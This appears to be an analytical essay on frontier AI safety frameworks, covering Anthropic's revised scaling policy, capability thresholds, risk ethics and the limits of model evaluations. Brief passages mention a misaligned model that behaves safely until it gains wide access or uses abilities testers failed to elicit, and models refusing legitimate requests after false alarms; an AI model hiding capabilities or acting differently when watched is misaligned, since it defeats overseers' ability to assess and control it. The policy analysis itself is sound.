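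Anthropic had two main reasons for the rewrite. First, it couldn't say in detail which safeguards future models would need, and it found lists of required controls "overly rigid". Second, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

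Only the second reason supports dropping the pledge. A company that doesn't know which safeguards it will need can still promise to pause until it has made a strong argument for safety.

The argument from competition relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose five companies have similar models. The first release creates a 5 per cent chance of a disaster, and each later one adds 0.1 percentage points. Each company can truthfully say that its release would add only 0.1 points if the other four went ahead, but together the five releases create a risk of 5.4 per cent. Version 3.0 partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

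### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that reach its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their protections.

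Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has one close rival that is careless. This may be the most likely situation, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur notes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. It is also the situation in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

Later versions of the policy haven't restored the pledge or added a cyber threshold. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Internal review may have weakened, since Version 3.0 promised feedback from "separate internal reviewers", while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises only to solicit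 comprehensive internal feedback.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases this conclusion on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the announcement, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Under the policy, meeting the threshold requires a pause only if Anthropic is also in one of the two competitive situations.

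### Was it right to drop the pledge?

Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if it couldn't make its models safe. Nathan Calvin also complains that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

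A personal commentary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But it concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was binding. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It says that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

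GovAI's argument is convincing if Anthropic would have broken the pledge anyway. But a pledge can influence a company even if the company might break it, because breaking it in public is embarrassing and managers may work harder on safety to avoid having to choose whether to break it. Anthropic dropped the pledge, and so lost this pressure, before the situation it feared had arisen.

The pledge had already become less credible. An early version of the policy promised that Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but a later version dropped this promise. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, note that no other framework they reviewed had included one.

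### Confidence that nobody has earned

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in early 2025. They wrote their critique for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about AI, but they speak only for themselves. They too think that a list of thresholds can't justify a decision to continue, but their alternative is much stricter than Anthropic's.

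Critics of fixed thresholds object that developers list the dangers they can foresee and implicitly treat everything else as safe. Google DeepMind, for instance, looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause a particular harm, but there may be no such set. A model might enable someone to develop an engineered pathogen because it has enough practical knowledge of biology, can learn any skill, or is very good at planning and delegating. Capabilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may cross an unlisted one at the same time. Safeguards against the first danger may do nothing about the second.

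Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including from dangers they haven't thought of. They also want developers to say how reliable their safeguards are, how often their tests miss something and how much residual risk they accept. Developers should then either "actually stop" or explain why continuing is worth it on balance. Collman and colleagues expect honest estimates to show that the risk is unacceptable.

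Unknown dangers are hard to quantify. A developer could start with its own record. If two of its last ten models turned out to have a dangerous ability that its tests had missed, it might assume a 20 per cent chance of missing one in the next. But that rate is little guide to how much harm a missed ability could do. Collman and colleagues accept that the number may be a guess, but they want developers to publish it so that others can criticise it and the developers can improve it.

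Someone more optimistic about AI could reply that this standard amounts to a ban, since nobody can show that a new kind of system has no unknown dangers. Collman and colleagues would probably accept that consequence for superintelligence, because they don't expect developers to find adequate safeguards against a misaligned one. But their standard lets a developer continue if it can defend the trade-off openly. Version 3.0 meets part of this standard by requiring Anthropic's risk reports to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but it moved away from the requirement that a developer be ready to stop.

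Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, suggests a less drastic way to put the burden of proof on developers. They would first use a highly capable system in a small, tightly controlled setting and expand its use only after a thorough safety evaluation at each stage. This could reveal some unknown dangers while few people were exposed to them. It would work less well for a model that behaved safely until it had wide access.

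### Who makes the judgement?

The main objection to overall judgement is that it is easier to bend than a fixed line, and the people judging have the most to gain. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards, and need their approval only if marginal risk is a major part of the argument. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

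A company that writes a safety case chooses the claim, the evidence and how much weight to give each piece. It can discount a worrying test result because it thinks the test is poor, and it may be right. Vague thresholds leave room for this too, but if a company ignores a clear threshold, outsiders can point to the rule it broke. To challenge an overall judgement, they have to show that the company reasoned badly, usually without seeing all the evidence. Anterola and colleagues therefore want minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, with companies free to adopt stricter ones.

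Companies can also use their discretion to be more careful. Mathur reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in general releases. But the same discretion allows a company to choose not to delay its next model.

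It would help if someone other than the developer made the judgement. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. But its own policy requires outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report on a model over the threshold for automated research leaves out significant information. The reviewers publish their findings but can't block anything. Under Amodei's proposed law, regulators could block a model.

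Kasirzadeh would also tie a company's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies its models. A company that expected to pay for underestimating a danger would have more reason to look for its own mistakes. However, that incentive would be weak where a mistake could lead to the worst disasters, since a company can't pay more than it has.

### How strong is strong enough?

A developer that writes a safety case still needs a standard for accepting it. Two reviewers could agree on all the evidence for the cyber model but disagree about whether to release it, because one accepts a 1 per cent chance of a severe attack and the other accepts only 0.1 per cent. If a regulator settles this with a number, it has set a risk threshold, which is hard to apply because the risk is hard to estimate.

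Instead of setting a fixed threshold, the regulator could state the standard in words and give someone the authority to judge whether it has been met. Criminal courts do this when they ask jurors to decide whether there is reasonable doubt. But jurors have no stake in the verdict, and both sides can challenge the evidence. Those safeguards are missing when a company approves its own safety case.

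Developers also need a rule for when to write a safety case, because writing a full one for every minor model would waste effort. In the framework that Collman and colleagues reviewed, Google DeepMind used its capability thresholds as that rule. Once a model reached a critical level, the company could make it generally available only after a governance body had found the safety case adequate.

A company can also include fixed lines in the safety case. The developer of the cyber model could promise to suspend access if more than one investigator in 300 got an account, or if the model ever attacked a target outside its list. These lines are easier to set than a threshold for all cyber capabilities, because they cover one system and one use, and they keep the main advantage of an advance commitment.

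## The moral objection to deciding by thresholds

Developers use thresholds and safety cases to show that the risk from a model is low enough. But it can be wrong to impose even a low risk on someone. A surgeon who operates without a patient's consent wrongs the patient, however safe the operation is. People who object to thresholds on moral grounds worry that AI companies are similarly imposing risk on billions of people without their consent.

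Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A threshold compares one quantity with a limit. The quantity might be what a model can do or how much harm it will probably cause.
2. Whether a developer may expose people to a risk also depends on who bears it, who gains, whether the people at risk agreed, and what else the developer could have done.
3. Two decisions can involve the same quantity but differ in these other respects.
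4. Therefore, the fact that a model is under the threshold doesn't show that the decision to train, use or release it is permissible.

The objection would hold even if developers could test models perfectly and had a threshold for every danger. It also doesn't depend on any one moral theory. Consequentialists, who judge decisions only by their consequences, may deny that consent matters in itself, but they still have to count the benefits of a release and compare it with the alternatives. A developer can't do either by checking whether a model is under a threshold.

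### Choice, benefits and alternatives

In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr used historical data to work out which risks society had accepted for which benefits. According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of a study by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, Starr hypothesized that people demand stricter standards for risks they don't choose. This seems reasonable, since a mountaineer who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on a climb can consistently object to a factory that imposes a 1 in 100,000 chance on her at home.

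However, people may have lived with risks in the past that they would not have agreed to, because they did not know about them or had no power to stop them.

In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) challenges the idea of a "de minimis" risk, one so small that nobody needs to think about it. He argues that we shouldn't judge a risk apart from the technology's benefits, or call it acceptable without considering the views of everyone it may affect. On this view, even a very small risk can be unacceptable if the technology brings no benefit, and a larger one can be acceptable if the benefits are great.

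The alternatives matter too. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats acceptable risk as a matter of choosing between options. An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, shows why this matters. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill can't tell which is which.

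If a complete cure is worth 100, relief is worth 90 and death is worth −100, then drug A is worth 90. Drugs B and C are each worth (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0, so Jill should prescribe drug A. But if the patient were dying and drug A didn't exist, she might be right to try drug B. Drug B carries a 50 per cent risk of death in both cases, so no limit on that risk could rule the drug out in the first case and allow it in the second.

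An AI developer also has alternatives to a public release, such as waiting six months or giving the model only to vetted users. If limiting access to vetted users would preserve nearly all the benefits at a hundredth of the risk, a public release might be wrong even though the model is below every threshold.

We would blame a doctor for prescribing a drug that might kill her patient when she had a safer one that would probably help, even if she got lucky and cured the patient. For the same reason, a developer can't show that a release was permissible by pointing out that nothing went wrong.

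### Who bears the risk and who gains

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes that anyone preparing a decision about risk should begin by identifying who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides. One person can have several of these roles, and some combinations are ethically problematic. The table below applies this to the public release of a powerful model.

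| Group | Bears the risk | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's leaders | Yes | Yes, often greatly | Yes |
| Its customers | Yes | Yes | No |
| People who never use the model | Yes | Perhaps indirectly | No |

The company's leaders would also suffer in a global catastrophe, so they have some reason to be careful. But they gain far more from the release than most people do. People who never use the model bear the risk, may get little in return and have no say in the decision.

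The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, whose books on risk include *Risk Analysis and Scientific Method* (1985), has long criticised risk assessors for paying too little attention to consent and distribution. A low average risk can be unfair if most of it falls on a few people. Workers who accept dangerous jobs often have few other options and little information about the danger, so their consent can be weak. AI raises the same problems. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help would probably kill more people in countries with poor hospitals, where few people own shares in AI companies. A customer who accepts a company's terms of service hasn't agreed to that risk on behalf of people in those countries.

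Risk analysts usually add up the benefits to everyone and accept a risk if the total is greater than the total expected harm. Ethics committees for clinical trials often use a stricter rule, which requires the benefits to each participant to outweigh that participant's own risks. Releasing a model that gave a billion people a small benefit and put a million others at risk without benefiting them might satisfy the risk analysts' rule but not the ethics committees'.

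If everyone at risk had to consent individually, though, any one of 8 billion people could stop a release. Hansson proposed a more practical condition in 2003, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers, for example, put each other at risk, but they all get to travel, and the same rules apply to everyone.

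This condition seems harder for frontier AI to meet. A farmer in Malawi can't impose a comparable risk on the company that imposes one on her, so the exchange of risk isn't mutual, as it is between drivers. She could still benefit overall if the model led to a malaria vaccine she could afford. A company could make this more likely by sharing the benefits widely and accepting liability for the harm it causes.

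Whether she benefits overall also depends on what we compare the release with. She might be better off than in a world without AI but worse off than in a world where companies developed it more slowly and safely. If the slower approach would bring her most of the same benefits, the company can't justify the extra risk to her by pointing to the vaccine.

### Eight thousand deaths

Two decisions that a threshold treats alike may differ in important ways, even if everyone bears the same risk. Imagine a company could release one of two AI systems, each of which would give each of the 8 billion people alive a one-in-a-million chance of dying. One is a medical system that occasionally makes a fatal mistake, and each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. The other is a research system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once and otherwise kills nobody. The expected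 number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases.

| | Medical system | Research system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| What will almost certainly happen | Between 7,700 and 8,300 people die | Nobody dies |
| Chance that everyone dies | Effectively zero | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Neither a limit on individual risk nor a limit on expected deaths can distinguish these systems. A regulator could add a stricter limit for large accidents, as the Dutch do for nuclear power. If the Dutch formula were extended to an accident that killed 8 billion people, it would allow a probability of at most about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, and the research system would fail that limit. But the regulator would need a moral reason to treat one large accident as worse than many small ones, and moral theories differ on this.

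Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a policy, but they disagree about when to ask. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. People often accept a slightly higher risk of a fatal accident to save half an hour by cycling instead of walking. If either AI system offered everyone a benefit worth a one-in-a-million risk, it seems nobody could reasonably reject it beforehand. Each person's prospects are the same under both systems, so an *ex ante* contractualist has no obvious reason to prefer one.

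*Ex post* contractualists consider what actually happens to each person. The medical system will kill about 8,000 people, and each of them will have a very strong complaint. Contractualists don't usually let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's death, so an *ex post* contractualist would probably reject the medical system if it only saved everyone a little time. The system would be much easier to defend if it also prevented deaths from other causes.

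*Ex post* contractualists find the research system harder to judge, because almost certainly nobody will have a complaint, but there is a tiny chance that everyone will. If they discount complaints that are unlikely to arise, they will find the research system much easier to justify than the medical one, which is certain to kill somebody. Many people would think the research system should be harder to justify, since only it could end humanity. If contractualists don't discount unlikely complaints at all, they will have to forbid almost everything, because almost any action could kill someone.

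Consequentialists multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. If they count only the deaths of people alive today, they will be indifferent between the two systems. But most would also count the future lives that extinction would prevent. If 100 billion people would otherwise live in the future, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction adds 100,000 expected lives to the loss, which makes the research system 13.5 times as bad as the medical one. A consequentialist who is especially averse to very bad outcomes would consider the difference even larger.

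Contractualists may struggle to accept this reasoning, because people who never exist can't reject a policy. But the two numbers alone aren't enough to apply either theory, because a developer also has to know how the risks are correlated and what people would get in return.

### Two skiers

A threshold can also give conflicting answers when someone uses it more than once. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made this argument in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) against absolutist moral theories, which forbid some acts, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the benefits.

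Absolutists have to decide what to do when they are unsure whether an act would break a rule. If they forbid every act that might kill an innocent person, they can't drive a friend to the airport, but if they forbid only acts that are certain to kill one, the rule will almost never apply. A natural solution is to set a probability threshold. They may then act below the threshold if the benefits are large enough, but no benefit can justify acting above it.

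Jackson and Smith imagine two skiers heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will trigger an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. Your moral theory lets you shoot someone who is trying to kill others, but never someone who endangers them by accident. You don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

If your threshold is 5 per cent and each skier independently has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − (0.96 × 0.96), or 7.84 per cent. That is above the threshold, so you may not shoot both, even though each shooting would be permissible on its own.

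Judging each shot separately leads to a result that seems absurd. You could shoot both skiers if you used two bullets, but not if you hit them both with one, because that single act would be over the threshold.

### Twenty models a year

The risks from AI releases also add up. Suppose a regulator lets companies release any model with less than a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Companies release twenty models a year, each with an independent chance of 0.1 per cent, half the threshold. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent, in the first year, and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, over ten years. To keep the ten-year risk down to 1 per cent, the companies would have to reduce the risk from each model to about 0.005 per cent, a twentieth of its original level.

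These figures depend on the risks being independent. If the whole danger came from one shared uncertainty, such as whether a widely used safety technique works, 200 releases might be only a little riskier than one. But a regulator couldn't just assume this, and a limit on each model gives companies no reason to find out whether it's true.

Accumulation is a practical problem for any regulator who looks at releases one at a time, but it leads to a contradiction like the skiers' only if the limit is absolute. A regulator who weighs risks against benefits can add up both. If each release does enough good to justify a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, then twenty releases that each do as much good can justify about 2 per cent. But some supporters of AI thresholds want an absolute limit. Raman and colleagues, for example, think no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, so they have to say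 whether "intolerable" applies to the risk from one release or to the combined risk from all of them.

Developers face a related problem if they treat any risk below a threshold as zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring improbable possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally, partly because the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. A developer that ignores every danger below 0.2 per cent would have to take a 0.3 per cent risk of a biological attack seriously. But if it listed attacks with viruses, bacteria and toxins separately, at 0.1 per cent each, it could ignore them all.

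### Can absolutists answer Jackson and Smith?

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, tie the threshold to what each individual can object to. Each skier can object to the 4 per cent chance that you will wrongly kill him, but the risk to the other skier doesn't add to his complaint. Since neither skier's risk is above the 5 per cent threshold, on this view you may shoot both.

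Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that this reply doesn't work when several acts endanger the same person. He grants that such cases may be rarer than those where the acts endanger different people. With AI, though, they could be the normal case. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, every release endangers the same 8 billion people, and after ten years each has faced an 18 per cent chance of death. The reply works better for harms that fall on different people each time, such as cyberattacks on different hospitals.

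Huemer also shows that a limit on the risk to each individual can permit terrible acts. In one example, a soldier in a just war may not impose more than a 10 per cent risk of wrongful death on anyone. He can end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it, which will kill a million innocent people. The limit forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying the city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk.

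The threshold could instead apply to the whole series of acts. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Even if every jury were extremely cautious, a country that held millions of trials would almost certainly punish some innocent people. And if each jury had to account for the risks other juries had taken, it would need more evidence to convict someone simply because there had been more trials that year.

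A shared limit makes more sense for AI than for juries. It would be unjust for the verdict in one trial to depend on the number of other trials, but companies have no comparable right to release a model. A regulator could set an annual risk budget for the industry and divide it among companies, as governments do with permits to pollute. If each company had its own fixed budget instead, the total risk would grow whenever a new company entered the market. Either kind of budget would require estimates of each model's risk that are good enough to add up, and nobody has these yet.

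Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends thresholds in two steps. He first tries to show that they needn't be arbitrary. In his example, you can go to a big game or help a friend paint her house, which you may have promised to do. You would enjoy the game more, but you think keeping a promise matters more than any enjoyment and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If there is at least a 50 per cent chance that you promised, helping is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney concludes you should help. This gives a principled threshold of 50 per cent, though it can be lower if you aren't sure you would enjoy the game.

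A threshold of 50 per cent is much too high for serious harms. Tarsney accepts that a judge shouldn't convict someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent, and he allows for stricter rules on other grounds. So his argument shows that a threshold can have a principled basis, but it doesn't give regulators a usable number for catastrophes.

In his second step, which deals with the skiers, Tarsney thinks that absolutists should judge each choice separately, even if you carry out two choices with one bullet. You may therefore shoot both skiers with one bullet as long as you had the option of shooting either one alone. If your only options are to shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with a 7.84 per cent risk, and you may not shoot. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but he thinks that absolutists have no better option.

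Tarsney explains why with a series of cases. A thousand people each run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If each of them may do this, it seems that one person may make the same thousand choices over a lifetime, or make them all at once by pressing a single button. Yet at least one innocent person will almost certainly die. In the last case, the person at the button knowingly kills ten innocent people, whose names she knows, to save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from making a thousand choices to making one.

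If Tarsney is right, it matters whether an industry's releases count as many choices or one. A company that releases a particular model makes one choice with a 0.1 per cent risk, but a regulator that adopts a rule for all future models makes a single choice covering 200 releases over ten years. His defence therefore seems to help the company more than the regulator.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, tries to identify which absolutist theories have this problem. He proves that a theory can't avoid it if it judges an act only by the act's own features, such as its risk, and also satisfies some plausible conditions. One of these is that if an act and a series of acts are morally equivalent, they should be equally permissible. But he argues that some theories can avoid the problem by comparing an act with the other available options.

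His result matters for capability thresholds because a developer that applies one looks only at the model. If a regulator asked for each release whether there was a less risky way to get the same benefit, a company couldn't justify the release only by showing that the model was under the threshold. The total risk could still become very large, but companies wouldn't be adding to it unnecessarily.

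Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests changing our idea of risk instead of our idea of rights. The risk of a harm can be understood as depending on how probable the harm is, or on how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for it to occur. On the second conception, if it would take something very strange for any given one of twenty bridges to collapse, it would also take something very strange for at least one of the twenty to collapse, so risk doesn't build up as it does on the first. This works better for bridges than for frontier AI, because engineers know what conditions are normal for a bridge.

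Huemer's own solution is to give up absolutism. If the certainty of breaking a moral rule counts against an act with weight *W*, then a probability *p* of breaking it counts with weight *p* × *W*. This removes the paradox of the skiers, and twenty releases count about twenty times as much as one. This is probably the simplest solution for regulators. They could still use a threshold to decide which models to examine, but they would have to keep a running total of the risk and compare it with the benefits.

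### Who may set the line?

Even if a threshold is in the right place, people can object to who set it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, is mainly concerned with military uses of AI and argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Khlaaf and West say that legislatures and civil society haven't yet agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, and that technologists have filled the gap with their own standards. In their view, technologists invoke an arms race with China to justify standards weaker than those for nuclear systems during the Cold War.

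They base much of their argument on Starr. He thought that in a democracy, a technologist's job ends with estimating the risks, and that putting technical experts in charge of the decision is a sign of an autocratic society. He also distinguished two ways of counting harm. We can add up the total, so that one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. Or we can treat each further day a person is disabled as worse than the last, so that the person disabled for a year counts for more. Starr thought autocracies give too much weight to the total, while democracies use both methods.

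A virologist knows more than most people about how much a model could help someone make a weapon, but that knowledge gives her no special authority to decide how much danger others must accept in return for better software. Under most safety frameworks, the same company estimates the risk, sets the limit and profits from the release.

But Khlaaf and West's account of how democracies set earlier limits seems too favourable. They describe broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, but Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Starr, who worked to commercialise nuclear power, recommended an upper limit for it of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk in everyday life. He was only making a recommendation, but if regulators adopt an expert's number without much debate, the public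 has little influence over it.

Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. They note that the choice of a standard can reflect an ethical viewpoint that people rarely make explicit, and that regulators can consult the public before choosing one. A consultation would be meaningful if people outside the industry could change the threshold.

National regulators can't represent everyone who bears the risk. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even if Americans set a threshold by a perfectly democratic process, most of the people an American model could harm would have no say in it. An international body would represent more of them, but it would take longer to set up, and some of its member governments wouldn't represent their own citizens.

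Whoever sets the threshold must also decide whose attitude to risk should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a government that can either reduce air pollution, which would lengthen everyone's life by about six months, or prevent fatal traffic accidents, which would lengthen the average life by three months. Cautious citizens might prefer to prevent the accidents, because an accident would be so much worse for the person it killed. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the government should judge the effects on each person by that person's own attitude to risk. Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious on someone else's behalf than that person would be. Neither view gives a company's founders a reason to expose the public to as much risk as they would accept for themselves.

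### Why have a threshold at all?

This objection doesn't mean that developers should wait until there is no risk. As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out, society would be impossible if nobody could do anything with a small chance of harming someone, such as driving a car. Delay can also cause deaths. If a model would help researchers cure a disease a year earlier, people will die because its developer waited, and they haven't agreed to the delay either.

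A public rule may also lead to better decisions than individual conscience. Predicting all the consequences of one act is often very hard. Working out which procedure would do well over many decisions can be easier, and consequentialists can support a threshold for that reason. *Risk within Reason* argues that society overreacts to some risks and almost ignores others, so a consistent rule could save lives. It also says that people often give too much weight to the uncertain risks of frontier technologies, which is a reason to be wary of thresholds that are too strict as well as ones that are too lax.

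A company could also skew its judgement that a release is fair to suit itself, as easily as it could skew its overall judgement that a model is safe. A threshold that ignores consent and distribution can still stop some releases that the company's leaders would otherwise have talked themselves into.

A regulator could also include some of the missing considerations in the threshold itself. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could set a lower limit for risks to people who get little benefit, or take account of the risk from earlier releases. Consent is harder to include, because how much say people had isn't a property of the model or of the harm it might cause.

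The best defence of thresholds is that staying below one needn't be sufficient for release. A restaurant has to pass a hygiene inspection before it can open, but passing doesn't entitle the owner to underpay the staff. A developer could likewise commit to never releasing a model above a certain threshold without safeguards, and to releasing a model below it only if the decision is also fair to the people at risk. The moral objection doesn't count against this use of thresholds.

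Even a necessary condition may need exceptions. During a pandemic, it might be right to release a model over the threshold if that were the only way to develop a treatment in time. But a developer that wanted an exception would at least have to explain why.

A company is treating a threshold as sufficient if, once a model is found to be under it, nobody asks who bears the risk, whether those people had any say, and whether there was a safer way to get the same benefits. If the company treated the threshold as only one condition, it would be able to point to models that were under the threshold but that it held back because of one of these concerns.

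## Whether tests can show which side of a threshold a model is on

A developer that treats a threshold as one condition among several still has to find out whether its model is below it. Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can break into that network, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Failure shows that the ability is absent only if the testers did enough to draw it out.

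Poor elicitation can make a model look far less capable than it is. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Whether the model crossed a threshold of 50 per cent would therefore have depended on how researchers tested it.

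The problem remains with newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

For misuse, testers only have to get at least as much out of a model as an attacker could. They have some advantage because they can use a version that doesn't refuse and train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state. Testers would also lose much of their advantage if someone stole the weights. A misaligned model acting on its own is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. Barnett and Thiergart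 conclude that tests of behaviour can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

Tests cannot establish the upper limit of a model's abilities with certainty, but a low score is still evidence, and it is stronger evidence if the testers wanted a high one. They do in AI research, because a developer profits from any method that makes its model a better researcher. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ruled out that GPT-5.5 had reached its High level for AI self-improvement, which it defines as matching a capable mid-career research engineer. One of its tests uses 20 problems that each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. The best score among the models it compared was 5.8 per cent, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to raise that score if it knew how. No company has a similar commercial reason to find out how well its model can help with a biological weapon.

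### Who has to prove what

A test can lead a developer to conclude that a dangerous model is below the threshold (a missed danger) or that a harmless one is above it (a false alarm). A missed danger could kill many people, while a false alarm delays useful products and makes models refuse legitimate requests from, for example, vaccine researchers.

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. A developer might treat a model as safe until someone shows that it is over the threshold, which favours release, or add safeguards whenever it can't rule that out, which favours caution.

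Suppose that missing a model over the threshold would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer should then add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold is more than 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent before testing, and the developer runs a test that catches nine out of ten models over the threshold and never flags one below it. If the model passes, the odds that it is over the threshold fall from 1:1 to 1:10, a chance of about 9 per cent, so the developer should still add safeguards. Passing a second test of the same quality would lower the chance to the 1 per cent cutoff, but only if that test also caught nine out of ten of those the first test missed.

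This burden of proof is easy to accept when the threshold requires more careful screening of conversations, but much harder when it requires stopping development, because a developer that can never rule out the danger would never be allowed to resume. People who agree about the evidence may therefore disagree about the rule, depending on what the threshold requires.

### How many clean runs are enough?

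Even with perfect elicitation, chance affects the result. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after *n* failures. For 10 failures, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent. A model that would succeed in a quarter of its attempts could therefore look incapable after ten.

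Testers need 59 runs with no successes to exclude a success rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and 299 to exclude 1 per cent. When the number of runs is large, dividing 3 by that number gives a good approximation of the lowest success rate they can exclude.

Even low rates matter if an attacker can keep trying, although failed attempts against a real company might alert its defenders.

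Published results don't always allow for small samples. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, which failed to complete a simulated network attack in all 10 runs, and Claude Opus 4.5, which failed in all 15. At 95 per cent confidence, those failures alone exclude only rates above 26 and 18 per cent. The models' average progress, half and a third of the attack, is separate evidence that the true rates may well have been below 5 per cent.

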